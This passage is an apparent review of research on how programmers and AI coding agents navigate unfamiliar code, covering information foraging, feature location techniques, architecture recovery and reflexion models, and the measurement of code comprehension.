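Developers choose which link to follow by estimating how useful it will be and how much effort it will take, and these estimates are often wrong. Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) found in *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* that more than half of the moves developers chose were less useful than they had expected, and almost 40% took more effort than they had expected.

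Some disappointment is inevitable even if developers' estimates are right on average, because someone who picks the most promising of several links will tend to pick one they have overestimated. The figures therefore don't prove that developers are bad at judging links, but they do suggest that names and other cues often lead developers to expect more than they find in the code. In an extreme case, the variable names in the method replaceChars misled three of the four experienced developers who saw them from the start.

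Underestimating a link can do more harm, because the programmer never follows it and so may never discover the mistake. The programmer who copied the NCHNGE line could have searched for the variable's other uses, but he already had a plausible guess, so the search probably seemed not worth the effort. Letovsky and Soloway give a similar explanation for why programmers leave some assumptions unchecked.

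### Showing newcomers where experts looked

If newcomers look in the wrong places because they misread the cues, better cues should help. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows novices experts' gaze patterns as cues inside the development environment IntelliJ. They recorded the patterns with an eye tracker while the experts worked on tasks in a codebase.

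In the experiment, forty novices read and edited code in two Java codebases, which had many files but were far smaller than a typical industrial system. Novices who had the tool read the files in a significantly different order from the control group, and their order was closer to the experts'. Kuang and colleagues also found signs that the tool reduced the time and mental effort the tasks required.

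The change in reading order is good evidence that visible cues affect where programmers look next, because the researchers changed the cues instead of only observing what programmers did. It is weaker evidence that the tool improves understanding, since a novice can follow an expert's path without knowing why the expert took it. The approach also requires an expert to have done the same task in the same code, which is unlikely when someone is investigating a new fault.

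### Asking an AI assistant

A developer with an AI assistant can ask a question instead of following a link. *Information Farming* (2026) argues that generative AI changes information seeking from foraging to farming, in which people grow the information they want. This perspective paper covers information seeking in general and has no data on developers.

The original theory may not need such a large change. Henley counts a text search as enrichment because it produces a new patch, the list of results. An assistant's answer is also a new patch. Programmers relied on enrichment before they had such assistants. *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* studied nine professionals, who spent half their time foraging and used enrichment more than the researchers had expected.

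On this view, developers should ask the assistant when they expect its answer to be worth more per minute than the best link on the screen, counting the time to write the question and check the reply. They have few cues to the answer's value because it doesn't exist until they ask. A wrong answer may also look as convincing as a right one, which makes it hard to estimate how long checking will take. To test the prediction, researchers would have to observe how developers choose between asking and browsing.

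An assistant's answer can also be a poor starting point for further searching. Kuang and colleagues cite a study in which Balfroid and colleagues had a language model write guided tours of code for new developers. The explanations lacked links and context, and did not indicate what was most important. Newer models may do better, but a developer who has to change the code still needs to get from an explanation to the relevant lines.

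### Whether the theory explains choices

Foraging theory is easy to apply after the fact. Scent is the programmer's own perception, so a researcher can say that whichever link someone followed had the strongest scent, or that someone went back to an old file because returning took little effort. In *An information foraging theory perspective on tools for debugging, refactoring, and reuse*, Fleming, Scaffidi and colleagues (2013) asked whether the theory's equations could explain why certain programming tools had succeeded. Such explanations may help designers, but they are a weak test of the theory because the researchers already knew which tools had worked.

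PFIS is a better test of the theory because researchers use it to calculate scent before they look at what programmers do. Its poor results for the missing feature could have counted against the theory. Lawrance and colleagues instead suggest that different tasks may need different versions of the model. This is reasonable, since shared words are only a rough measure of scent, but it means a failed prediction doesn't refute the theory.

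PFIS also leaves out most of the effort of following a link. It treats every link as a single click and ignores how long the code at the other end takes to read. In the example with getTitle and parseFeed, it would send most of its simulated programmers to whichever call shared more words with the bug report, even if checking that method took an hour. Its successes support the idea that programmers follow familiar words and available links, but they are little evidence that programmers maximise value per unit of effort.

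Lawrance and colleagues also claim that a model can predict navigation without referring to a programmer's hypotheses. In their recordings, programmers talked about scent roughly four times as often as about hypotheses. But this ratio depends heavily on how the researchers classified the remarks. They counted a remark as a hypothesis only if it was explicitly about where the bug was or how to fix it. When one programmer looked at part of the program and wondered whether "it" was in that directory, the researchers counted the remark as scent, though Brooks would probably have called it a hypothesis.

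The text of the bug report was also a better predictor of where programmers went than their own remarks were, which makes it a more practical input for a tool. Hypotheses may still be important, though. Lawrance and colleagues point out that people often leave them unspoken, and that a remark such as "Where is that?" contains almost nothing a computer can compare with the code.

Programmers also probably don't compare all the links they can see, since in Eclipse every name in the code can be a link. In Fu and Pirolli's model of web browsing, people judge links one after another and may settle for one that seems good enough. If programmers do the same, the order of links on the screen may matter as much as their scent. The theory can accommodate this behaviour too, but only without the rule that people choose the best link.

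A programmer's goal affects where they look. In *To fix or to learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) asked about half of 11 participants to fix a bug and the rest to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups looked in different kinds of places, used different kinds of information and succeeded with different tactics. Foraging theory can explain this as a difference in prey, but almost any theory of comprehension would predict that people with different goals read differently.

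A more direct test would ask programmers to estimate the value of each link in a short list, and the effort of following it, before they choose one. The theory predicts that they will choose the link with the highest ratio of value to effort. Someone who goes where the fault is most likely to be would choose parseFeed over getTitle, and someone who settles for the first promising link would choose whichever came first on the screen.

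## Finding the code that implements a feature

Information scent can guide a programmer from one piece of code to the next, but someone who has just received a bug report first needs a place to start. Feature location means finding the code that implements a given behaviour of a program, such as checking spelling or reserving a seat. The survey *Feature Location in Source Code* (Dit, Revelle and colleagues) limits the term to finding the starting point. Finding the other code that a change affects is a separate task called impact analysis.

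### The concept assignment problem

In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993) explain why even the starting point can be hard to find. They compare the description "reserves an airline seat" with code like this:

```
if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat)
    then reserve(seat, customer)
```

To maintain an airline program, a programmer has to know both the concepts in its description, such as airlines and passengers, and the values and operations in its code, as well as how they correspond. Biggerstaff and colleagues use the term "concept assignment problem" for the task of discovering the human concepts and matching them to pieces of code.

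The names make this match look easy. But a computer would do exactly the same thing if the code looked like this:

```
if (a = f(b)) && g(a)
    then h(a, c)
```

Code that reserves a seat can have the same structure as code that books a hotel room or lends a library book, so a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of code, can't identify the concept from structure alone. Parsing works better for concepts that consist of operations on data, such as sorting. For a concept like reserving a seat, readers have to weigh informal evidence, including names, comments, which statements are close together, and what programs of this kind usually contain, and their conclusion is plausible rather than certain.

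A longer example in the paper comes from a debugger, a tool that can stop a running program at a chosen place, called a breakpoint. The debugger does this by saving the original code at that place and replacing it with code that interrupts the program. A reader who knows this can guess the purpose of a table called brkat from its name and a comment about the locations of breakpoints. The reader then looks up which functions use the table and finds those that set and remove breakpoints.

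The function bpint3, which runs when the program reaches a breakpoint, is harder to find. The hardware starts it, so it does not appear in a call graph. The reader finds it by looking for functions outside the graph that use the same data.

This reader is hypothetical, but Biggerstaff and colleagues report that people used their analysis tool in similar ways on real programs. They also built an experimental assistant that combined clues from names and code with a model of the application domain, and suggested a concept when the evidence was strong enough. They therefore argue that parsing alone isn't enough to assign concepts, but they don't rule out computers doing it.

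### Comparing runs of the program

Wilde and Scully's technique, software reconnaissance, finds a feature's code by observing which code runs instead of interpreting names. The programmer runs the program once with the feature and once without it, records the functions that run each time, and keeps those that ran only with the feature.

Suppose a word processor has the four functions below. The programmer opens a document with no spelling mistakes and checks its spelling. For comparison, the programmer then opens the same document and counts its words.

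| Function | Runs when checking spelling | Runs when counting words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| openFile | Yes | Yes | Correctly removed |
| splitWords | Yes | Yes | Missed |
| isMisspelled | Yes | No | Found |
| suggest | No | No | Missed |

The subtraction leaves only isMisspelled. It misses suggest, which proposes corrections, because the document had no mistakes to correct. It also misses splitWords, which divides the text into words, because the word count uses it too. The programmer could find both by checking a document with a mistake in it and comparing that run with one that only opens the document. But choosing good runs requires some idea of how the program works. The technique also fails for features that are always active, such as displaying the text, because there is no run without them.

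Dit and colleagues report that in a study of industrial software, the technique never marked more than 13 functions for a feature. That is few enough to read easily, but the count doesn't measure how many relevant functions the technique missed. Recording can also slow a program down. One lightweight tool added 1% to the running time of the Apache web server, while other tools added between 7% and more than 2,000%.

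### Comparing words

Textual methods treat the names and comments in each function as a short text and rank the functions by their similarity to a query. Many use word weights and cosine similarity, as the navigation model PFIS does:

```
similarity = (q1 × f1 + q2 × f2 + ...) / (|q| × |f|)
```

Here q1 and f1 are the weights of the same word in the query and the function, and |q| and |f| are the square roots of the sums of the squared weights.

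Suppose the query is "document spelling". "Document" is common in this program and has a weight of 0.5, while "spelling" is rare and has a weight of 2. The function `suggest` contains "spelling" (2) and "word" (1), so its similarity to the query is 4 / (2.06 × 2.24), or 0.87. `openFile` contains "document" (0.5) and "file" (1), so its similarity is 0.11. But `isMisspelled`, which checks spelling, contains only "misspelled", "word" and "dictionary". It shares no words with the query, so it scores zero and ranks below `openFile`.

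Programmers searching unfamiliar code often miss what they need because they don't know which words were used in it. Latent semantic indexing reduces this problem by inferring which words are related from where they occur. If "spelling" and "dictionary" often appear together elsewhere in the program, a search for one can find a function that contains only the other. Marcus and colleagues tried this on the early web browser Mosaic and got better results than with grep, a tool that finds exact patterns of text. But no such method can compensate for uninformative names and comments.

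### Following dependencies

Static methods analyse code without running it. In a technique by Chen and Rajlich, the programmer chooses a starting function, and a tool displays the functions connected to it by calls or shared data. The programmer marks each as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool continues from the relevant ones.

In the word processor, someone who started at isMisspelled could move up to the function that calls it, then down to splitWords and suggest. The same links may also lead to code for menus and files. Since most parts of a program are connected somehow, static analysis tends to return too much code. To address this, Robillard ranked a function higher if it had few connections overall but many of them were to functions the programmer had already marked as relevant.

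Chen and Rajlich also tested their technique on Mosaic. A developer working on a maintenance task inspected only 22 of Mosaic's 984 functions, about 2%. This figure comes from a single case study and does not show whether any of the other 962 functions mattered.

### Combining the methods

These methods have different weaknesses, so researchers often combine them. A recording of a run includes most of the code a feature needs and a lot of irrelevant code. Comparing words can remove much of the irrelevant code, and following dependencies can recover functions whose words didn't match.

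Liu and colleagues record a single run of the feature, then rank only the functions that ran by their similarity to a query. The programmer no longer needs a second run for comparison, and the results exclude functions that mention spelling but did not run during the check. In tests on jEdit and Eclipse, this method generally ranked relevant functions higher than word similarity alone did.

A tool called Cerberus uses all three kinds of information. It was the most effective of several techniques tested on Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript. Researchers had located the code for more than 400 of Rhino's features by hand. However, the researchers who built Cerberus also created this test.

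It is hard to say how well feature location works in general. Dit and colleagues found that only 22 of 58 papers proposing a technique compared it with existing ones, and only three used a shared benchmark. When testing a technique, researchers often treat the code that programmers changed to fix a bug as the correct answer, but a fix may touch only part of a feature. Revelle and Poshyvanyk found that none of the ranking methods they tested was particularly good at finding nearly all of a feature's code.

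Better rankings of relevant code may not help programmers much. De Alwis and colleagues asked 18 professionals to plan changes to jEdit, first with Eclipse alone and then with one of three tools for exploring code. The tools had little effect, and differences between the tasks seemed to matter more.

### How people locate features by hand

Researchers proposed automated techniques for locating a feature's code long before they studied how programmers do it manually. Krüger, Berger and Leich (2018), in *Features and How to Find Them*, found only seven studies of manual feature location. The most detailed is by Wang, Peng and colleagues, who published it in 2011 and extended it in *How developers perform feature location tasks* (2013). Eighteen students and two full-time developers took part in their first experiment, and 18 students took part in two later ones. The four Java systems they used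 ranged from about 2,300 to 72,900 lines of code.

Participants first searched for a seed, a piece of code that clearly belonged to the feature. They then worked from the seed to related code and checked whether the code they had found belonged to the feature, often by editing it and running the program to see what changed.

Participants looked for seeds in three ways that resemble the automated methods. Some searched for keywords and refined the search when the results were poor. Others set breakpoints where they thought the feature might be and ran the program to see if it stopped there. The rest read the code and followed its calls and classes. A participant's knowledge, experience and preferences influenced the choice of method more than the task did.

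Professionals may rely less on running the program. Damevski, Shepherd and Pollock (2016), in *A Field Study of How Developers Locate Features in Source Code*, analysed about a month of activity by 67 professional developers and data from nearly 600 users of a search tool. According to Krüger and colleagues, 97% of the developers extended their seeds (the first relevant code they found) by exploring the code and 3% by running it. Developers usually started with a simple query, and Damevski and colleagues concluded that developers needed help writing better queries.

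Programmers seem to search more successfully in systems they know. Jordan and colleagues observed two professionals who knew their system of about 3 million lines, and only 29% of their searches failed, whereas searches often failed for the developers Ko and colleagues observed in unfamiliar code. An advantage is plausible because someone who knows a codebase also knows its vocabulary, but two people are too few to establish its size.

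### How AI coding agents locate code

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command, such as one to search text or open a file, reads the output, and chooses the next command. Some agents can also search by meaning. A model turns the query and each function into lists of numbers, and the search compares those lists.

In *RepoNav*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 560 reported issues in Python projects. An agent was correct if its top five suggestions included all the files and functions that the actual fix had changed. The table shows the average results for four search methods.

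| What the agent could use | All files found | All functions found |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commands only | 73% | 44% |
| Search by meaning | 75% | 48% |
| Search by meaning and a list of each file's functions | 76% | 51% |
| RepoNav | 77% | 56% |

RepoNav uses the same search but groups the results by file, shows a few other functions from each file and prompts the agent to compare them. The best of the seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, found all the files for 84% of issues and all the functions for 69%. None of them was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the best current agents probably do better.

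Agents that failed to find the right function had still found the right file in 44% to 58% of cases. Chai and colleagues attribute many of these failures to premature anchoring, in which an agent settles on a prominent function before looking at others nearby. The developers who misunderstood replaceChars made a similar mistake when they accepted what its variable names suggested. RepoNav reduces the problem, but with one model it used about twice as much text as the plain search and took 25 seconds per issue instead of 16.

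Language models are much better at finding the files to change when they explore the repository. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) scores lists of files from 0 (none correct) to 1 (exactly right). The model Haiku scored about 0.2 when it answered without exploring and between 0.65 and 0.7 when it worked as a set of agents. Models that answered without exploring did much better on the widely used project Ansible than on two others, where they often guessed the wrong folders. They may have remembered Ansible from their training.

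A simpler approach is to lead a model through fixed steps. In *Toward Linking Declined Proposals and Source Code* (2026), for example, a model picks directories, then files, then functions, using only the functions' signatures (their names and inputs) for the last step. The file-selection step of Agentless, the system that inspired this procedure, scored about 0.4 in the comparison of file lists.

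Agents also depend heavily on names. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* that bug reports often name the relevant files or functions. They wrote 25 queries without such hints, including one for all functions with more than 15 inputs except those called \_\_init\_\_. Leading systems did far worse on these queries. Xu and colleagues' own system did better by having a language model translate each query into a formal one, which a logic program then ran on facts extracted from the code.

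However, these queries don't test concept assignment, because a function's number of inputs is a formal property that a parser can count, not a human concept like reserving a seat. The systems Xu and colleagues tested were good at using the informal clues that Biggerstaff and colleagues considered hard for computers, but did poorly on these queries, which a short conventional program can answer.

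### Whether locating code shows understanding

Biggerstaff and colleagues say that people understand a program when they can explain its structure, behaviour and relation to the application domain in terms other than those of the code. Locating a feature only links a concept to some code. Someone who searches for "spelling" and opens the first result may find the right function without being able to explain how it works.

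An agent's correct answer may also come from the issue report or from memory. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 fixes by an agent using GPT-4, in which 33% of the problem descriptions already contained the complete solution. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for memory by giving models an issue's identifier and a small part of its description, but no access to the code. A model that can name the affected file and reproduce the fix from so little information is probably recalling them.

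Checking a location by changing the code, as Wang and colleagues' participants did, provides stronger evidence. A person or agent that correctly predicts the effect of a change must know something about what the code does, but that knowledge may cover only the feature in question. For example, someone could correctly predict that changing splitWords to divide words at hyphens will stop the spelling checker from rejecting "well-known", but not realise that it will also change the word count.

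## Recovering a system's architecture from its code

A programmer who changes splitWords needs to know that the word count also uses it. Large systems have far too many such dependencies to learn one at a time. *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques* (Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues, 2017) reports almost 300,000 in the code of the web browser Chromium. Architecture recovery means inferring a system's main parts and their dependencies from its code, which leaves a newcomer with a few dozen things to learn. Documents could describe the architecture instead, but many projects have no such documents or have let them go out of date.

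### Intended and actual architecture

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) defines an architecture by its elements, form and rationale. The elements are the parts that process data, the data itself, and connections such as calls. The form is the rules about which elements developers may use and how they may interact. The rationale is the reasoning behind those rules.

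A system's intended architecture is the one its designers had in mind, while its actual architecture is the structure of the code. Perry and Wolf blame the brittleness of ageing systems partly on erosion, in which developers violate the architecture, and partly on drift, in which they make changes without attending to it. They compare erosion to removing a load-bearing wall. Drift is less likely to end in disaster, but it makes the architecture less clear and therefore easier to violate.

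Suppose the designers of an online shop decided that only the pricing code may read prices from the database. If a developer makes a web page read a price directly, that change erodes the architecture. Putting a new discount in a file of miscellaneous functions breaks no rule, but it makes it harder for the next person to tell where the pricing code ends. Many people no longer separate these two kinds of change, and according to *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), they often use "erosion" for any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture.

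### Checking a drawing against the code

Engineers often sketch a system as boxes and arrows, and these sketches almost always contain errors. *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) describes a method for finding them.

The engineer first draws the expected parts and dependencies. For the shop, these might be three boxes called Pages, Pricing and Storage, with one arrow from Pages to Pricing and another from Pricing to Storage. The engineer then writes a map that assigns files to boxes by name or folder:

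```
files named page_*          -> Pages
files in the folder pricing -> Pricing
files named db_*            -> Storage
```

Another tool extracts the calls from the code. Suppose it finds three:

| Call in the code | Arrow between boxes |
|---|---|
| showCart in page_cart calls addUp in pricing | Pages → Pricing |
| showCart in page_cart calls readPrice in db_items | Pages → Storage |
| showItem in page_item calls readPrice in db_items | Pages → Storage |

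The reflexion tool uses the map to turn each call into an arrow, as in the second column. If H is the set of arrows in the drawing and M is the set from the code, it then computes:

```
convergences = H ∩ M = {Pages → Pricing}
divergences  = M \ H = {Pages → Storage}
absences     = H \ M = {Pricing → Storage}
```

A convergence is a dependency in both the drawing and the code. A divergence is a dependency only in the code, and an absence is one only in the drawing. Here the pages themselves read the stored prices and pass them to the pricing code, so anyone who changes how the shop stores prices has to check the pages too. The engineer can select the unexpected arrow to see the two calls that produced it, then correct the drawing or the map and run the tool again.

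The tool has no information about what the boxes mean. A divergence may be a developer's violation or the engineer's mistake, and an absence may only mean that a file is missing from the map.

Murphy and colleagues describe a developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory and wanted to understand NetBSD, a Unix system he had not seen, with about 250,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. He drew eight boxes from experience, wrote a seven-line map that covered only the files he cared about, and worked through several models in an hour. One divergence was a set of calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. After looking at these calls, he concluded that the file system contained optimizations that relied on information from the pager. He was reading a whole subsystem top-down, using the drawing as a hypothesis and the tool to check it against the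 code.

### The Excel case

The largest early test was at Microsoft, where an engineer was planning to extract components from the spreadsheet program Excel. A tool extracted 119,637 calls and uses of shared data from about 1.2 million lines of code. The engineer's drawing had 15 boxes, but the map between the code and the drawing grew to 971 lines. He computed new models several times a day. This would have been impractical with an early version of the tool, which took 40 minutes per model, but a faster version took two to four minutes, depending on the computer.

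*Reengineering with reflexion models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1997) describes how a Microsoft engineer produced a first model of Excel's code in a day and refined it for four weeks. He estimated that learning the code equally well by other available means might have taken up to two years.

That estimate is one person's guess about something he didn't try, and nobody tested his knowledge of the code. He had also worked at Microsoft for more than ten years. In a comment in University of Washington slides, he said that the method had "confirmed suspicions" about Excel's structure and let him pinpoint the deviations, so he evidently already knew something about it. The case is good evidence that the method works on a million lines of code and that a professional found it worth a month of his time, but it is little evidence of how quickly a newcomer without such suspicions would learn.

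### The extracted architecture of Linux

Bowman, Holt and Brewster (1999), in *Linux as a Case Study*, made a similar comparison for the Linux kernel, whose overall structure nobody had documented. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the processor, memory and devices. At the time, it had about 800,000 lines of code in 1,682 files.

They derived the conceptual architecture, the structure as developers think of it, from documents about individual parts of Linux and descriptions of the related systems Unix and Minix. It had seven subsystems with 19 dependencies between them. For example, they expected the memory manager to depend on the file system, because the memory manager moves data to disk when memory runs short.

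The researchers derived the concrete architecture from the code. One tool listed which functions called each other and which variables they used, and another combined these into dependencies between files. They assigned every file to a subsystem by hand, using its folder, name and comments, and read the code only as a last resort. The second tool could then work out which subsystems depended on which.

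Seven subsystems can have at most 7 × 6 = 42 dependencies, counting each direction separately. The code had 37. The documents had suggested only 19, so at least 18 of the dependencies in the code were unexpected.

The documents omitted some dependencies. They suggested that only users' programs relied on the interprocess communication subsystem, but the rest of the kernel also used its synchronization functions. In other cases, developers had spread one job over several subsystems. For example, one special file system reports on the state of the kernel, and the code that produces these reports is spread throughout the kernel.

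The researchers also expected file systems that store files on other computers to call the network code, but found the network code calling two of these file systems directly. Finally, developers had bypassed existing interfaces, sometimes for speed and sometimes, it seems, for convenience. In one file, a developer wrote that some of the contents didn't really belong there but any other place was probably as bad.

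Bypassing an interface is close to what Perry and Wolf mean by erosion. The other reasons are different, because the 19 expected dependencies came from the researchers' own reading of incomplete documents, and Linux developers had never agreed to follow them. The study is therefore better evidence of how far documents can mislead a newcomer than of how far the kernel had decayed.

The total of 37 also makes the kernel look more tangled than it was, because a dependency counts the same whether it consists of one call or a thousand. For example, the process scheduler depended on the device drivers only through a function that prints messages. Bowman and colleagues suggest leaving such dependencies out of the conceptual architecture because they make it harder to understand. Inside the file system, they found more dependencies than they expected, but its structure broadly matched the documents.

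### Grouping files automatically

In the Excel and Linux studies, people decided which files belonged together. Clustering algorithms are designed to automate this decision. They usually take a graph of files linked by dependencies and output groups of files that should correspond to the system's components.

Many of the algorithms need a measure of how similar two files are. A simple one is:

```
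similarity = dependencies in common / all dependencies of either file
```

If page_cart depends on db_items, pricing and a file of layout functions, and page_item depends on db_items and the layout file, they share two of three dependencies, which gives them a similarity of 0.67. A hierarchical clustering algorithm starts with each file in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups and recalculates the similarities until it reaches the number of groups the user asked for. Files that nearly everything uses, such as the layout file, can make unrelated files look similar.

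Other algorithms work differently. Bunch gives a score to a complete grouping and keeps changing the grouping as long as the score improves. One version of such a score rates each group like this:

```
CF = inside / (inside + 0.5 × crossing)
```

Here "inside" is the number of dependencies within the group and "crossing" is the number that enter or leave it. A group with six dependencies inside and four crossing scores 6 / (6 + 4/2), or 0.75. A single group containing the whole system scores 1, the maximum, although the reader learns nothing from it. ACDC instead looks for a file that lies on every path to certain other files, and groups those files with it. ARC ignores dependencies and infers topics from the words in names and comments.

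The results also depend on how researchers extract the dependencies. A C file can include another file without using anything in it, and it can use a function in a file it doesn't include directly. In Bash, a program that runs the commands users type, include declarations revealed only four of the 1,035 dependencies between the files that contain most of the working code.

### Scoring the groups

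To evaluate an algorithm, researchers compare its groups with a ground truth, an architecture that the system's developers have approved. The most common score is MoJoFM:

```
MoJoFM = (1 − mno(A, B) / max mno(any A, B)) × 100%
```

A is the algorithm's grouping and B is the ground truth. The function mno gives the smallest number of steps that turn A into B, where a step either moves one file to another group or joins two groups. The formula divides this by the number of steps needed from the worst possible grouping.

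Suppose six files belong in the groups {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and an algorithm produces {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Moving c to the first group corrects this in one step. The worst groupings, such as one with each file in its own group, need four steps, so the algorithm's score is (1 − 1/4) × 100%, or 75%.

*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) compared six techniques on eight systems. ARC and ACDC routinely did best, but even their accuracy was surprisingly low. Lutellier and colleagues repeated the comparison on five systems with better dependency data and added two baselines, k-means (a general-purpose clustering algorithm) and each system's own folders. The table shows some of the MoJoFM scores. The last column shows the proportion of real components that ACDC closely matched. A group closely matches a component if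 the files they have in common make up more than half of the larger of the two.

| System | Lines of code | ACDC | ARC | k-means | Folders | Components ACDC matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 10 million | 73% | 54% | 43% | 69% | 17% |
| ITK | 1 million | 52% | 24% | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Bash | 115,000 | 57% | 43% | 55% | 57% | 27% |
| Hadoop | 87,000 | 41% | 35% | 29% | 63% | 7% |
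| ArchStudio | 55,000 | 77% | 56% | 39% | 88% | 56% |

ACDC scored higher than the folder structure only on Chromium, and that result is doubtful. ACDC divided Chromium into more than 2,000 groups, while the ground truth has 67. MoJoFM penalizes this only lightly, because joining two groups counts as one step however many files they contain. When the researchers showed ACDC's groups to a Chromium developer, he said most of them made no sense.

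The folders had an advantage, however, because developers create folders to reflect their idea of the architecture, and the researchers started from the folders and build files when they worked out Chromium's ground truth. On another measure, which also counts the steps needed to add or remove files and groups, most of the algorithms beat the folders for Chromium, ITK and Bash. Even so, a newcomer who wants an overview of a system would probably do well to look at its folders before running any of these algorithms.

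### Disagreement about the correct answer

Ground-truth architectures are scarce because they take so much work to produce. Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2013), in *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures*, argued that the field needed a shared set of them, since nobody can properly evaluate a recovery technique without one. According to Lutellier and colleagues, recovering the architectures of seven systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines took an average of 107 hours each. Recovering Chromium's took two years of meetings and e-mails with its developers.

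Experts may also disagree about the result. Chromium has two modules for displaying content with the graphics processor, one in the webkit folder and one in the content folder. The ground truth groups them because they do related work, but a developer responsible for everything in the webkit folder might reasonably keep them apart. Architects disagree, too, about whether an architecture should have parts within parts. Chromium's developers thought of theirs as nested, and the researchers had to flatten it because most algorithms produce a simple list of groups.

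Lutellier and colleagues had one approved architecture per system, so a low score could mean that an algorithm was wrong or that it had found a division another expert would accept. To tell which, researchers would need several experts to describe the same system independently, then score their descriptions against each other. If two experts agreed only 75% by MoJoFM, we could not reasonably expect an algorithm to score higher. The Chromium developer's complaint suggests that the algorithms have not yet reached that level.

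### Recovery with language models

Clustering algorithms can count the words and dependencies that files share, but they can't determine what a file is for. In *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply that information. Their system, SemRef, starts from another tool's groups, which are often very uneven in size. For ArchStudio, a tool called ACDC produced 241 groups, including one with 246 files and 80 with a single file each.

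SemRef has the model summarise each file, then uses the summaries to split large groups and merge single files. Next, it looks for files that depend more strongly on another group than on their own. A dependency on a file that many others use counts for less, which reduces the problem of the shared layout file. The model compares the two groups and decides whether to move the file. Finally, SemRef arranges the groups in a hierarchy and goes through them again from the top.

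Zhang and colleagues applied SemRef to the output of ten tools on nine systems. Depending on the measure, it achieved 18% to 43% of the possible improvement. MoJoFM scores more than doubled on average, but no score can exceed 100%, so many of them must have been low to begin with.

The model's training data may have included some of these systems, since they are well-known projects with published ground truths. Zhang and colleagues told the model to ignore any prior knowledge of a project when summarising files, but an instruction can't guarantee that it did. A test on private code would show how much of the improvement comes from reading the files.

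Other recent systems give the model facts that a conventional program has extracted. In *ArchAgent*, Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that their system generated more accurate architectures when it had information about dependencies. *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (2026), which deals with robot software, warns that a model without such constraints may invent components or connections. Its method therefore records the evidence found at each stage so that an engineer can check it.

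Detecting erosion requires specifying the intended architecture as well as recovering the actual one. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which language models help resolve violations of an architecture and find harmful patterns in a design. A model could also propose an intended architecture from old documents, but it would face the same problem as the researchers who studied Linux, because the designers may have wanted a dependency that the documents don't mention.

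### What a newcomer can do with the diagram

A newcomer can use a recovered diagram to decide where to start reading, which parts to treat as black boxes and which parts a change might affect. In the online shop, the arrow from Pages to Storage would lead them to code they would miss if they read only the pricing files. How much this helps is uncertain. Lutellier and colleagues point out that accuracy scores can't show whether an architecture is good enough for maintenance work, and the Excel engineer's estimate is not experimental evidence.

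Diagrams made from source code also leave out some connections. A C program can store a function's address in a variable and call the function later, and the tool that Lutellier and colleagues used could not follow such calls.

The biggest omission from a recovered architecture is the reasons for the design. The developer studying NetBSD learned what the calls to the pager were for by looking at each one. Bowman and colleagues could not explain several dependencies in the Linux file system even after examining the code and the documents, and the people who know such reasons may no longer be around to ask.

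Even a complete diagram that included shared variables would only have pointed the programmer who copied the NCHNGE line to the main part of the program. He would still have had to read the code there to learn what the count was for.

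## Measuring whether a programmer has understood

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from how people perform on a task, and the result depends on which task they choose. The programmer who copied the NCHNGE line, for example, could have said correctly what the variable contained, but he would probably have failed a question about how restoring a record should change it.

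### Tasks and measures

A comprehension proxy pairs a task, such as predicting a program's output, with a measure, such as how long the task takes. The table lists common tasks in the 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues surveyed. Some experiments used several tasks. Its examples refer to the nine-line program that averages numbers until it reaches the end marker 99999.

| Task | Experiments | Example |
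|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Does the count include the end marker? |
| Predict the output | 26 | What is the average if the input is 4, 8, 99999? |
| Summarise the code | 22 | "It averages the numbers before the end marker" |
| Rate how understandable the code is | 10 | "Fairly easy" |
| Find a fault | 7 | Why is the average wrong if line 5 is missing? |
| Recall the code | 7 | Write down the nine lines from memory |

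Correctness was the most common measure, used in 70 of the 95 papers. Time and ratings became more popular over the decades, and more than a quarter of the papers from the 2010s used a physiological measure such as eye movements or brain activity.

These tasks don't all require the same kind of understanding. A participant can tell whether the count starts at zero by looking at line 2, without knowing that the program calculates an average. Someone who has understood the code may still be unable to recall its exact lines. Fixing a fault takes problem-solving skill as well as comprehension, so a participant may understand the code and still fail to fix it.

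Most of the papers don't define comprehension, and hardly any justify their tasks with a theory such as the integrated model. According to Wyrich and colleagues, researchers often define what they are measuring only by how they measure it. Two experiments on "comprehension" can therefore produce different results because one tested memory and the other tested the ability to trace values.

### Checking proxies against expert judgement

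*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 proxies for comprehension with the judgement of professionals. It used eight Java methods of 18 to 22 lines from large open-source projects, each of which readers could understand without seeing the rest of the project. One method checked whether a project's name was valid, and another calculated an angle from two coordinates.

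Five experienced software engineers ranked the eight methods from easiest to hardest to understand. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts first make independent judgements, then read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. In the first round, the engineers disagreed about which method was harder in 13 of the 28 possible pairs. After the third round, which included an anonymous online discussion, they still disagreed about four.

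Next, 44 computer science students worked on the same methods. For each method, they wrote a summary, predicted the output for a given input, answered a question about syntax, and rated the difficulty of the method and the task. For the method that checks names, they had to predict what it would return for the name "al_" and, for the syntax question, say whether a certain constant appeared in a condition.

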